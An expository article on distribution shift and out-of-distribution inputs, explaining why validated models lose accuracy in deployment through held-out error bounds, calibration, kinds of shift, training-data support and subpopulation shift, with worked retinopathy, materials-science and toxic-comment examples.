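# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs: why well-validated models fail in deployment

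## What a validation score promises

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an input of a kind that the training data did not contain. Either can lower the accuracy of a model that passed all its developers' tests, and either can result in wrong answers given with high confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists ordinary examples, such as a medical model moved to a different hospital, a vision system given a new camera and used in a new climate, and a language model used under new laws and by new users. The developers' tests may have been sound in all of these cases.

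### Expected loss and held-out loss

A model here is a rule that takes an input and returns an answer. Suppose the input is a photograph of the back of the eye and the answer is whether the patient has diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. To build the model, developers collect labelled examples (photographs with a specialist's diagnosis attached) and run a training procedure that searches a very large set of candidate rules for one whose answers match the labels.

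A loss function assigns a number to the disagreement between a prediction and the correct answer. Classification usually uses zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate and accuracy is one minus that. Some purposes need a different loss. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 for the call-out, but the error rate counts both mistakes equally.

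The specialists have already diagnosed the collected photographs, so good answers on those are worth little in themselves. What matters is how the model does on cases still to come. Some kinds of eye, disease and image are common and others rare, and a probability distribution over pairs of input $x$ and correct answer $y$ assigns each its probability. Call the distribution behind the training and validation examples $P$, the training distribution. The expected loss of a model $f$ under $P$ is its average loss over everything $P$ could produce, each case weighted by its probability:

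$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody has $P$, only a finite sample from it. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples away from the training procedure and average the loss over these $n$ held-out cases:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

A few thousand photographs can stand in for all of $P$ partly because their average loss is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$. The model was built without the held-out examples, so replacing any of them with a fresh case from $P$ would leave it unchanged. Each held-out loss therefore has expected value $R_P(f)$, and so does the average. Lack of bias is not enough on its own, since a single held-out case also gives an unbiased estimate, and under zero-one loss that estimate is always 0% or 100%.

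The rest of the answer is concentration: averages of many independent quantities rarely stray far from their expected value. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact for independent losses between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from $n$ flips, with a wrong answer in place of heads. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. For 10,000 held-out cases this is 0.0136, so with 95% probability the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy under $P$. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 13.6 points with 100.

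This bound is a worst-case figure. For a model with an accuracy near 94%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of roughly half a point at $n = 10{,}000$. The bound does not depend on the size of the model, the number of pixels or the difficulty of the task, so developers can measure a model's accuracy under $P$ to within a point or so while knowing next to nothing about how it reaches its answers.

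### The condition behind the guarantee

The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the data, one of which is that the held-out cases are independent of each other. If 10,000 photographs include 20 from each of 500 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 500, for which the margin is 6.1 points. Seldin warns that with dependent data the average may converge more slowly than the theorems state, or may not converge at all.

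The other assumption is that future cases come from the same $P$. A random split of one dataset guarantees this for the held-out set, so the held-out score can't reveal a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. Suppose one hospital photographed most of its sick patients with a camera that leaves a mark in the corner of the image. A model that responds to the mark will do well in training and equally well on the held-out photographs, because the mark appears in both. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee make this point about random splits in general in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). They also discuss a real retinopathy system that showed high sensitivity and specificity against ophthalmologists' judgements in a retrospective evaluation. They accept that evidence for the task of finding the disease in photographs, but ask for further validation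 before a particular clinic relies on the system for referrals, since its patients and image quality may differ.

Some distribution shift can be tested for before deployment. If the examples are dated, Seldin suggests training on the earlier ones and validating on the later ones to estimate how much performance varies over time. But a split by date can only reveal changes that happened within the dataset. Deployment can also cause shift. For example, a model that predicts congestion on a network link becomes wrong once operators use its predictions to reroute traffic.

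Call the distribution of the cases the model receives in use $Q$, the deployment distribution. Zhao writes the expected loss under $Q$ as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. By itself this is only bookkeeping, since $\Delta$ is by definition whatever difference there is (it can even be negative, if the new cases are easier). It becomes more useful with the held-out average written in:

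$$R_Q(f) = \hat R(f) + \big(R_P(f) - \hat R(f)\big) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the term in brackets, which shrinks towards zero as the held-out set grows, but it does not apply to $\Delta$. A team that increases its held-out set from 10,000 cases to a million narrows its margin from 1.4 points to about 0.14, but learns nothing more about the clinic down the road.

Zhao gives three reasons why $\Delta$ can be large for a model with tiny loss under $P$: the new inputs lie in a region the training data did not cover, the correct answers follow a different rule, or the model relies on a shortcut like the mark in the corner. A more ordinary reason, which Zhao does not list, is that the model may always have done worse on some familiar kind of patient, and $Q$ may contain more of them.

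### Overfitting and worn-out test sets

Overfitting, in the strict sense, is a gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss under $P$. The clearest example in Seldin's textbook is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its training loss is zero because each training example is most similar to itself, but it makes mistakes on new cases from $P$. People often call any disappointing model overfitted, which conflates problems that have different remedies.

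Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the average training loss because the training procedure chooses the model after seeing the data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls a dataset "bad" for a given model if the model's average loss on it is far from its expected loss. The inequality shows that bad datasets are rare for any one fixed model, but a training procedure could still choose, for each dataset, a model for which that dataset is bad. Held-out data avoid this problem because the model is chosen before anyone looks at them.

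Strictly speaking, a held-out set gives an unbiased score only the first time it is used. If developers score several models on it and keep the best, part of that model's lead is luck. The effect is mild for $M$ candidates fixed beforehand. The margin of error becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2M/0.05)/2n}$, which at $n = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1{,}000$ is 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. This is why careful teams keep both a validation set for choosing among candidates and a test set for the final measurement. Seldin stresses that calling data a "test set" does not prevent this bias. If a team dislikes its test result, tries another method and keeps whichever did better, it has used its test set as a second validation set.

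In theory, the guarantee weakens when each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score also keeps the changes that raised it by chance, and these chance gains accumulate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that the bound is then exponentially worse in the number of models, and guarantees nothing once there are as many models as test cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for reusing a held-out set many times, with a proof that it avoids overfitting.

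Evidence on how often this happens in practice has changed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly against one test set and the organisers then score the best entries on a second, unused one. It reported that this comparison frequently revealed significant overfitting to the first set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later examined more than a hundred such competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Its finding deserves more weight than the earlier impression because the review was systematic.

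Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled pictures, by carefully following the original procedures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that accuracy generally fell on the new pictures, but newer models still did better than older ones. If overuse of the old test set had caused the fall, it would have hurt the newer models most, because they had had more opportunity to adapt to that set. The more likely cause is some difference between the old and new pictures. The essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports more broadly that the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. A clinic that picks the best of five models by their test scores may thus choose well and still be wrong about how accurate its choice will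 be.

Overfitting and overused test sets lead people to misestimate $R_P(f)$, and a fresh sample from $P$ will expose the error. Under distribution shift, the estimate of $R_P(f)$ can be excellent, and a fresh sample from $P$ will confirm it, but the loss in deployment will still be $R_Q(f)$.

### Confidence and calibration

An expected loss is an average over a population. A doctor looking at one photograph wants to know whether to trust the model's answer for it, and an average accuracy of 94% doesn't identify which 6% of answers are wrong. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) write in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the language of distributional shift suits population measures such as expected loss, while trust in individual predictions depends on where a particular model is competent. Even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, a model may do badly on rare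 inputs if it saw few examples of them in training.

Most classifiers produce a number that looks like an answer to the doctor's question. The model computes a score for each class it was trained to recognize. A function called softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 67%, 24% and 9%. The largest, here 67%, is the model's confidence in its top answer.

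Nothing in that arithmetic makes the 67% correct as a probability. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The common summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. One sorts the held-out answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

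$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Take 1,000 held-out photographs, with invented numbers:

| Answers in the group | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 552 | 92% | 3 points |
| 300 | 80% | 216 | 72% | 8 points |
| 100 | 60% | 65 | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.7 points. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, but these gaps do not cancel because the formula uses their absolute values. Overall, average confidence is 87% and accuracy is 83.3%, a difference of only 3.7 points. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the answers. A low value also doesn't prove that the confidence is useful. A model that assigned 83.3% to every answer would have an error of zero here, but its confidence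 would not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Calibration, like accuracy, depends on both the model and the distribution. Developers measure it on held-out cases from $P$, and Sinha and colleagues write that it is generally difficult to keep confidence calibrated once the distribution shifts.

### Two clinics

Suppose the retinopathy model was trained on data from a hospital where 80% of the patients were under sixty. It correctly classifies 96% of the younger patients and 86% of the older ones, for an overall accuracy of 94%. Tests on a large held-out set confirm this figure, and two clinics buy the model.

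The first clinic has the same cameras as the hospital, but its district has aged, and 70% of its patients are now over sixty. If photographs and disease look the same within each age group as they did at the hospital, the model is as accurate on each group as it was there, and its overall accuracy at the clinic is 0.3 × 96 + 0.7 × 86, or 89%. Anyone with the clinic's appointment book and the hospital's held-out results could have calculated the five-point drop in advance.

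The second clinic has the same mix of patients as the hospital but buys a type of retinal scanner that isn't in the training data. Its images differ in colour, sharpness and field of view. Accuracy there might be 93% or 60%, and recalculating the held-out results can't show which, because none of the held-out images came from such a scanner. The model will still return an answer and a confidence for every image. Which of these two changes a clinic faces determines how much it can find out before relying on the model's answers, and whether the model's confidence would fall along with its accuracy.

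## Where the line between the two runs

Both clinics in the retinopathy example differ from the hospital, so $P \neq Q$ in both cases. But whether the hospital's test results still apply depends on which part of the distribution has changed and on whether the training data contained the kinds of input that each clinic receives.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under either distribution, the probability of a photograph $x$ with diagnosis $y$ factors in two ways:

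$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that a photograph turns up, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each diagnosis given that photograph. $p(y)$ is how common each diagnosis is, and $p(x\mid y)$ describes what eyes with a given diagnosis look like. The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A clinic might receive more blurred photographs than the hospital did, while the correct diagnosis for any given photograph stays the same. Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. A clinic that only sees patients with symptoms might have a higher proportion with the disease, but diseased eyes would look the same as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists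 other names for label shift, including prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. Under concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes. A new guideline might classify as disease a mild change that specialists used to consider healthy. The photographs would be the same as before, but some of the old labels would now be wrong.

Label shift and concept shift can overlap. Suppose small red dots show up in 80% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with dots has it with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If 30% of patients have it, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. Label shift has changed $p(y\mid x)$, so this also meets the definition of concept shift, even though the disease itself is the same. The term "concept shift" is more useful when reserved for a change in the disease or in how specialists diagnose it.

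Label shift can also coincide with covariate shift. If a photograph always settles the diagnosis, $p(y\mid x)$ is 0 or 1 for every photograph and does not change when the disease rate rises, so the rise fits both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out this overlap, which disappears only if the definition of covariate shift also requires $p(x\mid y)$ to change. A clinic may also have more blurred photographs and more disease at once. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) analyses a family of shifts that includes covariate shift, label shift and some mixtures of them, and shows that nobody can fully identify which member of the family has occurred without labels from the new population or further assumptions.

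### Overlap and the density ratio

None of these definitions mentions whether the training data contained the new inputs. The clinic with older patients and the clinic with the new scanner can both be cases of covariate shift, as long as each image still has the diagnosis it would have had before. The support of $P$ distinguishes the two cases. It is roughly the set of inputs to which $P$ gives positive probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the exact definition, in which a point is in the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability.

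The condition that matters for prediction is absolute continuity. $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if every set of inputs with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Put loosely, $Q$ puts weight only where $P$ does. (This is slightly stricter than asking for one support to contain the other. If $P$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Q$ always gives exactly 0.5, that point is in the support of $P$ but has probability zero under it.) When the condition holds, there is a density ratio

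$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is how many times more probable an input is in deployment than in training. Write $L(x)$ for the model's average loss on input $x$. If the correct answers haven't changed, $L(x)$ is the same under both distributions, and

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals. The left-hand side is the loss in deployment, and the right-hand side uses only cases from $P$, each weighted by $w(x)$. Developers who know the ratio can therefore estimate the deployment loss from the held-out data they already have, and can use the same weights to retrain the model.

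If $Q$ gives weight to an input that has probability zero under $P$, computing $w(x)$ would mean dividing by zero. The sum over $P$ leaves that input out, and reweighting the old cases can't restore it. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of Chen and Xia's work, compares this problem with the positivity assumption in causal inference and the overlap requirement in importance sampling. Positivity fails, for example, if no child in a trial took the drug, so the trial can't be used to estimate the drug's effect on children.

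Chen and Xia draw a further consequence that I think is underappreciated in the usual taxonomy.

$P$ does not determine the conditional probability $p(y\mid x)$ where $p(x)$ is zero. The new scanner's images have zero probability under $P$, so the question of whether the relation between images and diagnoses has changed for them has no answer. Chen and Xia prove that the standard measure of concept shift is arbitrary in this situation and cannot be estimated from data. The distinction between covariate and concept shift applies only where the two distributions overlap.

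Their remedy is to match deployment inputs to nearby training inputs using optimal transport, which keeps the total distance small, and then to compare the answers within each pair. This bounds the deployment loss even without overlap, but only if the model's output and the loss change no faster than some fixed rate as their inputs change. In effect, the method replaces overlap with an assumption about closeness, and someone still has to choose a distance in which a scanner's images count as close to a camera's.

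### Three groups of patients

Suppose 90% of the retinopathy model's training cases (group A) have clear photographs, and the model is 95% accurate on them. The other 10% (group B) have cataracts that blur the photograph, and the model is 70% accurate on those. Its validation accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%.

Suppose a clinic opens where half the patients have cataracts. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for every photograph in group A, and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for every photograph in group B. Weighting each held-out case by its ratio gives an expected accuracy of 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70, or 82.5%. If the photographs and diagnoses within each group are distributed as they were at the hospital, the clinic can compute this ten-point fall before using the model on any patients.

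At another clinic, 20% of the images come from a scanner that the training data did not include. Call these group C. The other 80% keep the old mix, so they contribute 0.8 × 92.5, or 74 points. Group C contributes anything from 0 to 20 points:

| Cases | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 90% | 10% | none | 92.5% |
| Equal mix | 50% | 50% | none | 82.5% |
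| New scanner | 72% | 8% | 20% | 74% to 94% |

The width of the range equals group C's share of the cases. The top of the range is above the validation score because the scanner's images might be easier to read than the camera's. Being outside the support therefore limits what the old data can show, and actual accuracy may turn out better than under a shift that everyone could foresee. Labelled images from the scanner would help a lot. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 of them give group C's accuracy to within 13.6 points, which is 2.7 points of overall accuracy. If group C instead consisted of patients with a disease for which the model has no label, every answer for them would be wrong and overall accuracy would be exactly 74%.

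Concept shift breaks the calculation in another way. Suppose the new guideline reverses the correct answer for a tenth of group A. If the model had all of those cases right before, its accuracy on the group falls to 85%. If the reversed cases include all those it had wrong, accuracy stays at 95%. The developers can't tell from the old labels which has happened, even though every photograph is of a familiar kind. They have no scanner images to grade, but they still have the photographs, which specialists can regrade under the new guideline.

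### Populations and single inputs

A patient from group A at the clinic with the equal mix has a photograph just like those in the training data, and the model is as reliable on it as it was at the hospital. Inspecting her photograph could not reveal the distribution shift, because the shift is a change in how often patients like her turn up.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an extreme example. The training inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the deployment inputs are drawn from one with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1. Nearly all the deployment inputs lie close to zero, where the training density is highest, so each one looks more ordinary than a typical training example. The shift can be detected only from a batch of inputs. For example, twenty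 numbers in a row within 0.3 of zero would be unremarkable in deployment but would almost never occur in training.

"Out of distribution", by contrast, can describe a single image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) frames detecting such inputs as a hypothesis test of whether a single sample $x$ came from $P$ or from some other distribution. If inputs from outside the support of $P$ have positive probability in deployment, then $Q$ must differ from $P$, but the reverse doesn't follow, as the equal-mix clinic shows.

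An outlier is an improbable input that still comes from the training distribution $P$, such as a very strange photograph. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers. They object to using it to decide which of two distributions an input came from, because the answer also depends on the other distribution.

### Conflicting uses of the terms

Many authors use "out of distribution" for populations too. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call test data OOD whenever the joint distribution differs from the one in training. By that definition, all the patients at the equal-mix clinic are OOD, even though each belongs to a group seen in training. They also define semantic shift as any change in $p(y\mid x)$, such as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox. The term therefore covers both a revised guideline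 and a missing class, although regrading old photographs helps only with the revised guideline.

"Covariate shift" is similarly ambiguous. Tamang and colleagues apply it to any change in the inputs that leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged. Jaziri and colleagues also require the test inputs to include regions disjoint from the training inputs, so the equal-mix clinic would not qualify. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses "distribution shift" for one of two kinds of OOD sample, images that look different but keep their labels. A claim that a method is robust to covariate shift may therefore concern new proportions, new kinds of input or both.

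In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) argue that this ambiguity is a safety risk, because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. They criticise the definition of OOD as a difference in distribution and replace it with four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They also offer researchers a template for stating which shifts their work covers.

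These types don't correspond exactly to whether inputs fall inside or outside the support of the training distribution. A complement is what lies outside a set, so inputs unlike any in training fit most naturally under complement distributions. A transformation can produce inputs inside or outside the support. Darkening a photograph slightly may give an image that the hospital's camera could easily have produced, while inverting its colours will not. Related distributions can also be of either kind, since the clinic with more cataracts and the clinic with the new scanner are both related to the hospital.

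*OoD-Bench* (2021) draws a line closer to the one used here, separating diversity shift from correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) explains diversity shift as test data coming from a region of the input space unseen in training, and correlation shift as a misleading association in the training data changing or reversing. *OoD-Bench* measured both shifts in existing datasets and found that one or the other dominates most of them. Most of the algorithms it tested performed better on one group of datasets than on the other, which is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice.

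Even so, correlation shift can produce test inputs outside the support of the training data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example in which every square in the training data is red, every ellipse is yellow and every heart is blue, but shape and colour are independent in the test data. The training data contains only three of the nine possible combinations, so two thirds of the test cases are outside the support, although each shape and each colour is familiar. If the training data had included even a few examples of every combination, the same test would have changed only their proportions.

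### Extrapolation in high dimensions

A more basic objection is that nearly every input to a modern model is outside its training data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new input as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training examples and as extrapolation if it falls outside. The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all the examples. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

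Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of $N$ earlier points goes to 0 if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 1 if it is above. For $d = 100$ that threshold is about 11 trillion, and a small colour picture has thousands of dimensions. They also tested random subsets of the 512 features that a common image network computes. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures, but the share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They conclude that current models almost always extrapolate, and that extrapolation is therefore compatible with excellent performance.

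Extrapolating in this sense doesn't make an input OOD. The hull depends on a finite sample, whereas the support is a property of $P$. Nearly every held-out photograph at the hospital is outside the hull of the training set, but a fresh photograph from $P$ is in the support of $P$ with probability one, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies. An input can also be inside the hull and outside the support. If all the training points lie on a ring, the centre of the ring is inside the hull but has no training points near it.

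The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the hull to test familiarity than against the idea of support. Balestriero and colleagues themselves say it challenges the usual definition of interpolation as an indicator of performance. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already noted that the hull test becomes useless when dimensions outnumber examples.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, also disputes the conclusion about extrapolation. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then used a second network to compress the 128 features in the last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and most test pictures were inside the hull in that compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this kind of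 argument by showing that even data on a one-dimensional curve need exponentially many examples for interpolation if the curve bends through many dimensions. The two papers disagree because they use different coordinates. A point halfway along a curve is between its neighbours when measured along the curve, but off the straight line joining them when measured in the surrounding space.

Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding is more useful for the question of support. When he kept 16 numbers, about half of the test pictures were inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network would classify a picture correctly, and being inside the hull added little reliable information. The experiments cover only simple networks and two small datasets, but they suggest that having training examples nearby is what matters.

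### Few examples and low density

Low density under $P$ is not a reliable test of whether an input is unfamiliar, as Zhang and Wischik explain. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell about 32 units away because there is far more volume at that distance. The ball of radius 1 around the centre has a higher density than anywhere outside it, yet it will almost certainly never contain a training example.

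Something similar seems to happen with real pictures. Earlier researchers trained a model to estimate the density of CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, and found that it assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures. They explained that the house numbers have roughly the same average as the CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution.

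The strict definition of support has this problem too, because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so no input is outside its support. In the earlier example, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1. In one dimension, the density ratio is never more than 10, and about 8% of training examples lie within 0.1 of zero, so the old data are informative. If the same change happens in each of 1,000 dimensions, the ratio at a typical deployment point is around $10^{785}$. The ratio exists and the formula for $R_Q(f)$ is still true, but no training set will ever contain such a point to apply the weight to. For practical purposes, an input is inside the support if the training data contain enough examples of its kind to learn from.

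### How many examples are enough

No sharp threshold separates enough examples from too few. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) treats unseen data as a special case of what it calls low-data drift, in which some kinds of input are rare in training and common in the test. In the hospital example, 1,000 of the 10,000 held-out cases come from group B, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the model's accuracy on that group to within 4.3 points. If group B were only 0.1% of the hospital's patients, there would be ten cases, and the margin would be 43 points in either direction. At a clinic where half the patients belong to group B, that uncertainty alone would make overall accuracy uncertain by about 21 points either way, compared with 25 if there were no cases at all. So when a group has only ten held-out cases, a change in its proportion makes accuracy almost as hard to forecast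 as a new kind of input would.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Most OOD image benchmarks count an image as OOD if its label is missing from the training set. Long and colleagues found that this produces absurd cases. A picture labelled "African bush elephant" can count as OOD for a model trained on "African elephant". So can a picture of an athlete in a T-shirt, even when "T-shirt" is a training label.

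They replaced the yes-or-no label with measured distances. Using features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, they measured how far each picture in a large collection was from the nearest training picture, separately for content and style. They divided each distance into eight levels, which gave 64 groups. Most detection methods did far better on pictures with very different content than on those with nearly the same content. A method's overall score on such a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many borderline pictures the benchmark contains.

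This is a good objection to sorting individual images into two bins, but it is weaker for a population, where one can ask what share of deployment cases has few or no similar training examples. If 20% of a clinic's images come from a new scanner and another 1% are borderline, counting the borderline images as unfamiliar widens the accuracy range from 20 points to 21.

### Materials that only looked new

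Judging what is similar is harder when the inputs aren't pictures. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict properties of crystals. The main property was formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They built more than 700 tests, each time removing one group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and testing on that group.

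The models did well on most of these tests, even though common sense would call them all OOD. Li and colleagues scored predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they left out one element at a time from a database of about 146,000 materials, a neural network that represents crystals as graphs scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68%. The failures were concentrated in a few nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

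To explain the difference, they looked at where the test materials lay in the models' own representations, and counted a material as covered if the density of training examples around it was above a threshold:

| Materials left out of training | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing any element of the fifth period | 93% |

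In the oxygen test, $R^2$ was above 0.9 for the covered materials and close to 0 for the rest. Li and colleagues argue that success on materials with five or more elements, which other researchers had presented as an emergent ability of large models, is mostly interpolation.

They measured coverage after reducing each representation to two dimensions with a method called UMAP, and they report that density in the resulting map does not correlate perfectly with error. Balestriero and colleagues had tested eight other methods of this type on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner of such a cube lies between the others, but many appeared to in the resulting pictures. The percentages in the table could therefore be too high. The gap in accuracy between covered and uncovered materials also depends on the map, since it determines which materials fall in which group. But the prediction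 errors don't come from the map, and a map that sorted materials at random would not have produced such a gap.

The study also shows that the same crystal can be a familiar input for one model and an OOD input for another. Most of the models describe an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can fall between elements that were included. A language model that read text descriptions of the crystals did worst in most of the tests with a missing element, despite scoring well on ordinary held-out data. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats the element's symbol as a new word with no learned relation to the other symbols.

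More training data helped only on materials that the training data covered. Errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. Li and colleagues also removed everything containing hydrogen from a database of about a million materials, then increased the training set from 10,000 examples to a million. The error on ordinary held-out materials kept falling, but the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold.

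## Familiar inputs in new proportions

If the training data cover every kind of input that occurs in deployment, and the correct answers haven't changed, a model's accuracy can fall only because the mix of inputs has changed. Researchers call this subpopulation shift when they can divide the inputs into named groups. Each group's share changes, but the inputs within it look the same and have the same correct answers as before.

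### Groups that an average hides

Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in training, $q_g$ its share in deployment, and $R_g$ the model's expected loss on it. The change in overall loss is

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,R_g.$$

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that this change depends on how far the proportions move, how much the group losses differ, and whether the shift is towards or away from the groups with high loss. With two groups, it equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference in loss between the groups. In the cataract example, the share of cataract patients rose by 40 percentage points and the model was 25 points less accurate on them, so accuracy fell by 0.4 × 25, or 10 points. A model that was equally accurate on every group would lose no accuracy, however the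 proportions changed.

Since $R_Q$ is a weighted average of the group losses, it can't exceed the largest of them. The model's accuracy on any mix of the groups is therefore at least its accuracy on its weakest group, which is called worst-group accuracy.

That floor can be far below the average. CivilComments is a dataset of about 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowdworkers marked each comment as toxic or not and recorded whether it mentioned any of eight demographic identities. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, splits the comments by identity and toxicity into 16 overlapping groups. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that every group in the test data also occurs in the training data.

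A language model trained in the standard way on these comments had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. It correctly classified 57.4% of toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam. On a forum where such comments were common, a filter using this model would miss more than four in ten of them, despite the model's average test accuracy of 92%.

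The average looked so good partly because toxic comments are a minority of the data. *WILDS* reports that when toxic and non-toxic comments were sampled equally during training, average accuracy fell to 89.8% and worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. A related method that also balanced the two classes did about as well, but it still wrongly flagged 28% of harmless comments that mention Black identity, compared with 7% of those that mention Christian identity. Also balancing the training data by mentions of Black identity made little difference. The four methods that did so had worst-group accuracies between 65.6% and 70.0%.

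Some of the remaining gap may come from noisy labels, which changing the training proportions would not fix. *WILDS* cautions that crowdworkers may disagree more about comments that mention certain groups, which would make those labels noisier. Training a model only on comments that mention one group could test this, but comments mentioning Black identity make up under 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model.

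### Shortcut features

A model can also perform poorly on a group because of the training proportions themselves. A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct answer in most training cases without being the reason for it, like the camera mark in the corner of the retinal photographs. A model that relies on such a feature does well until cases where the feature predicts the wrong answer become common.

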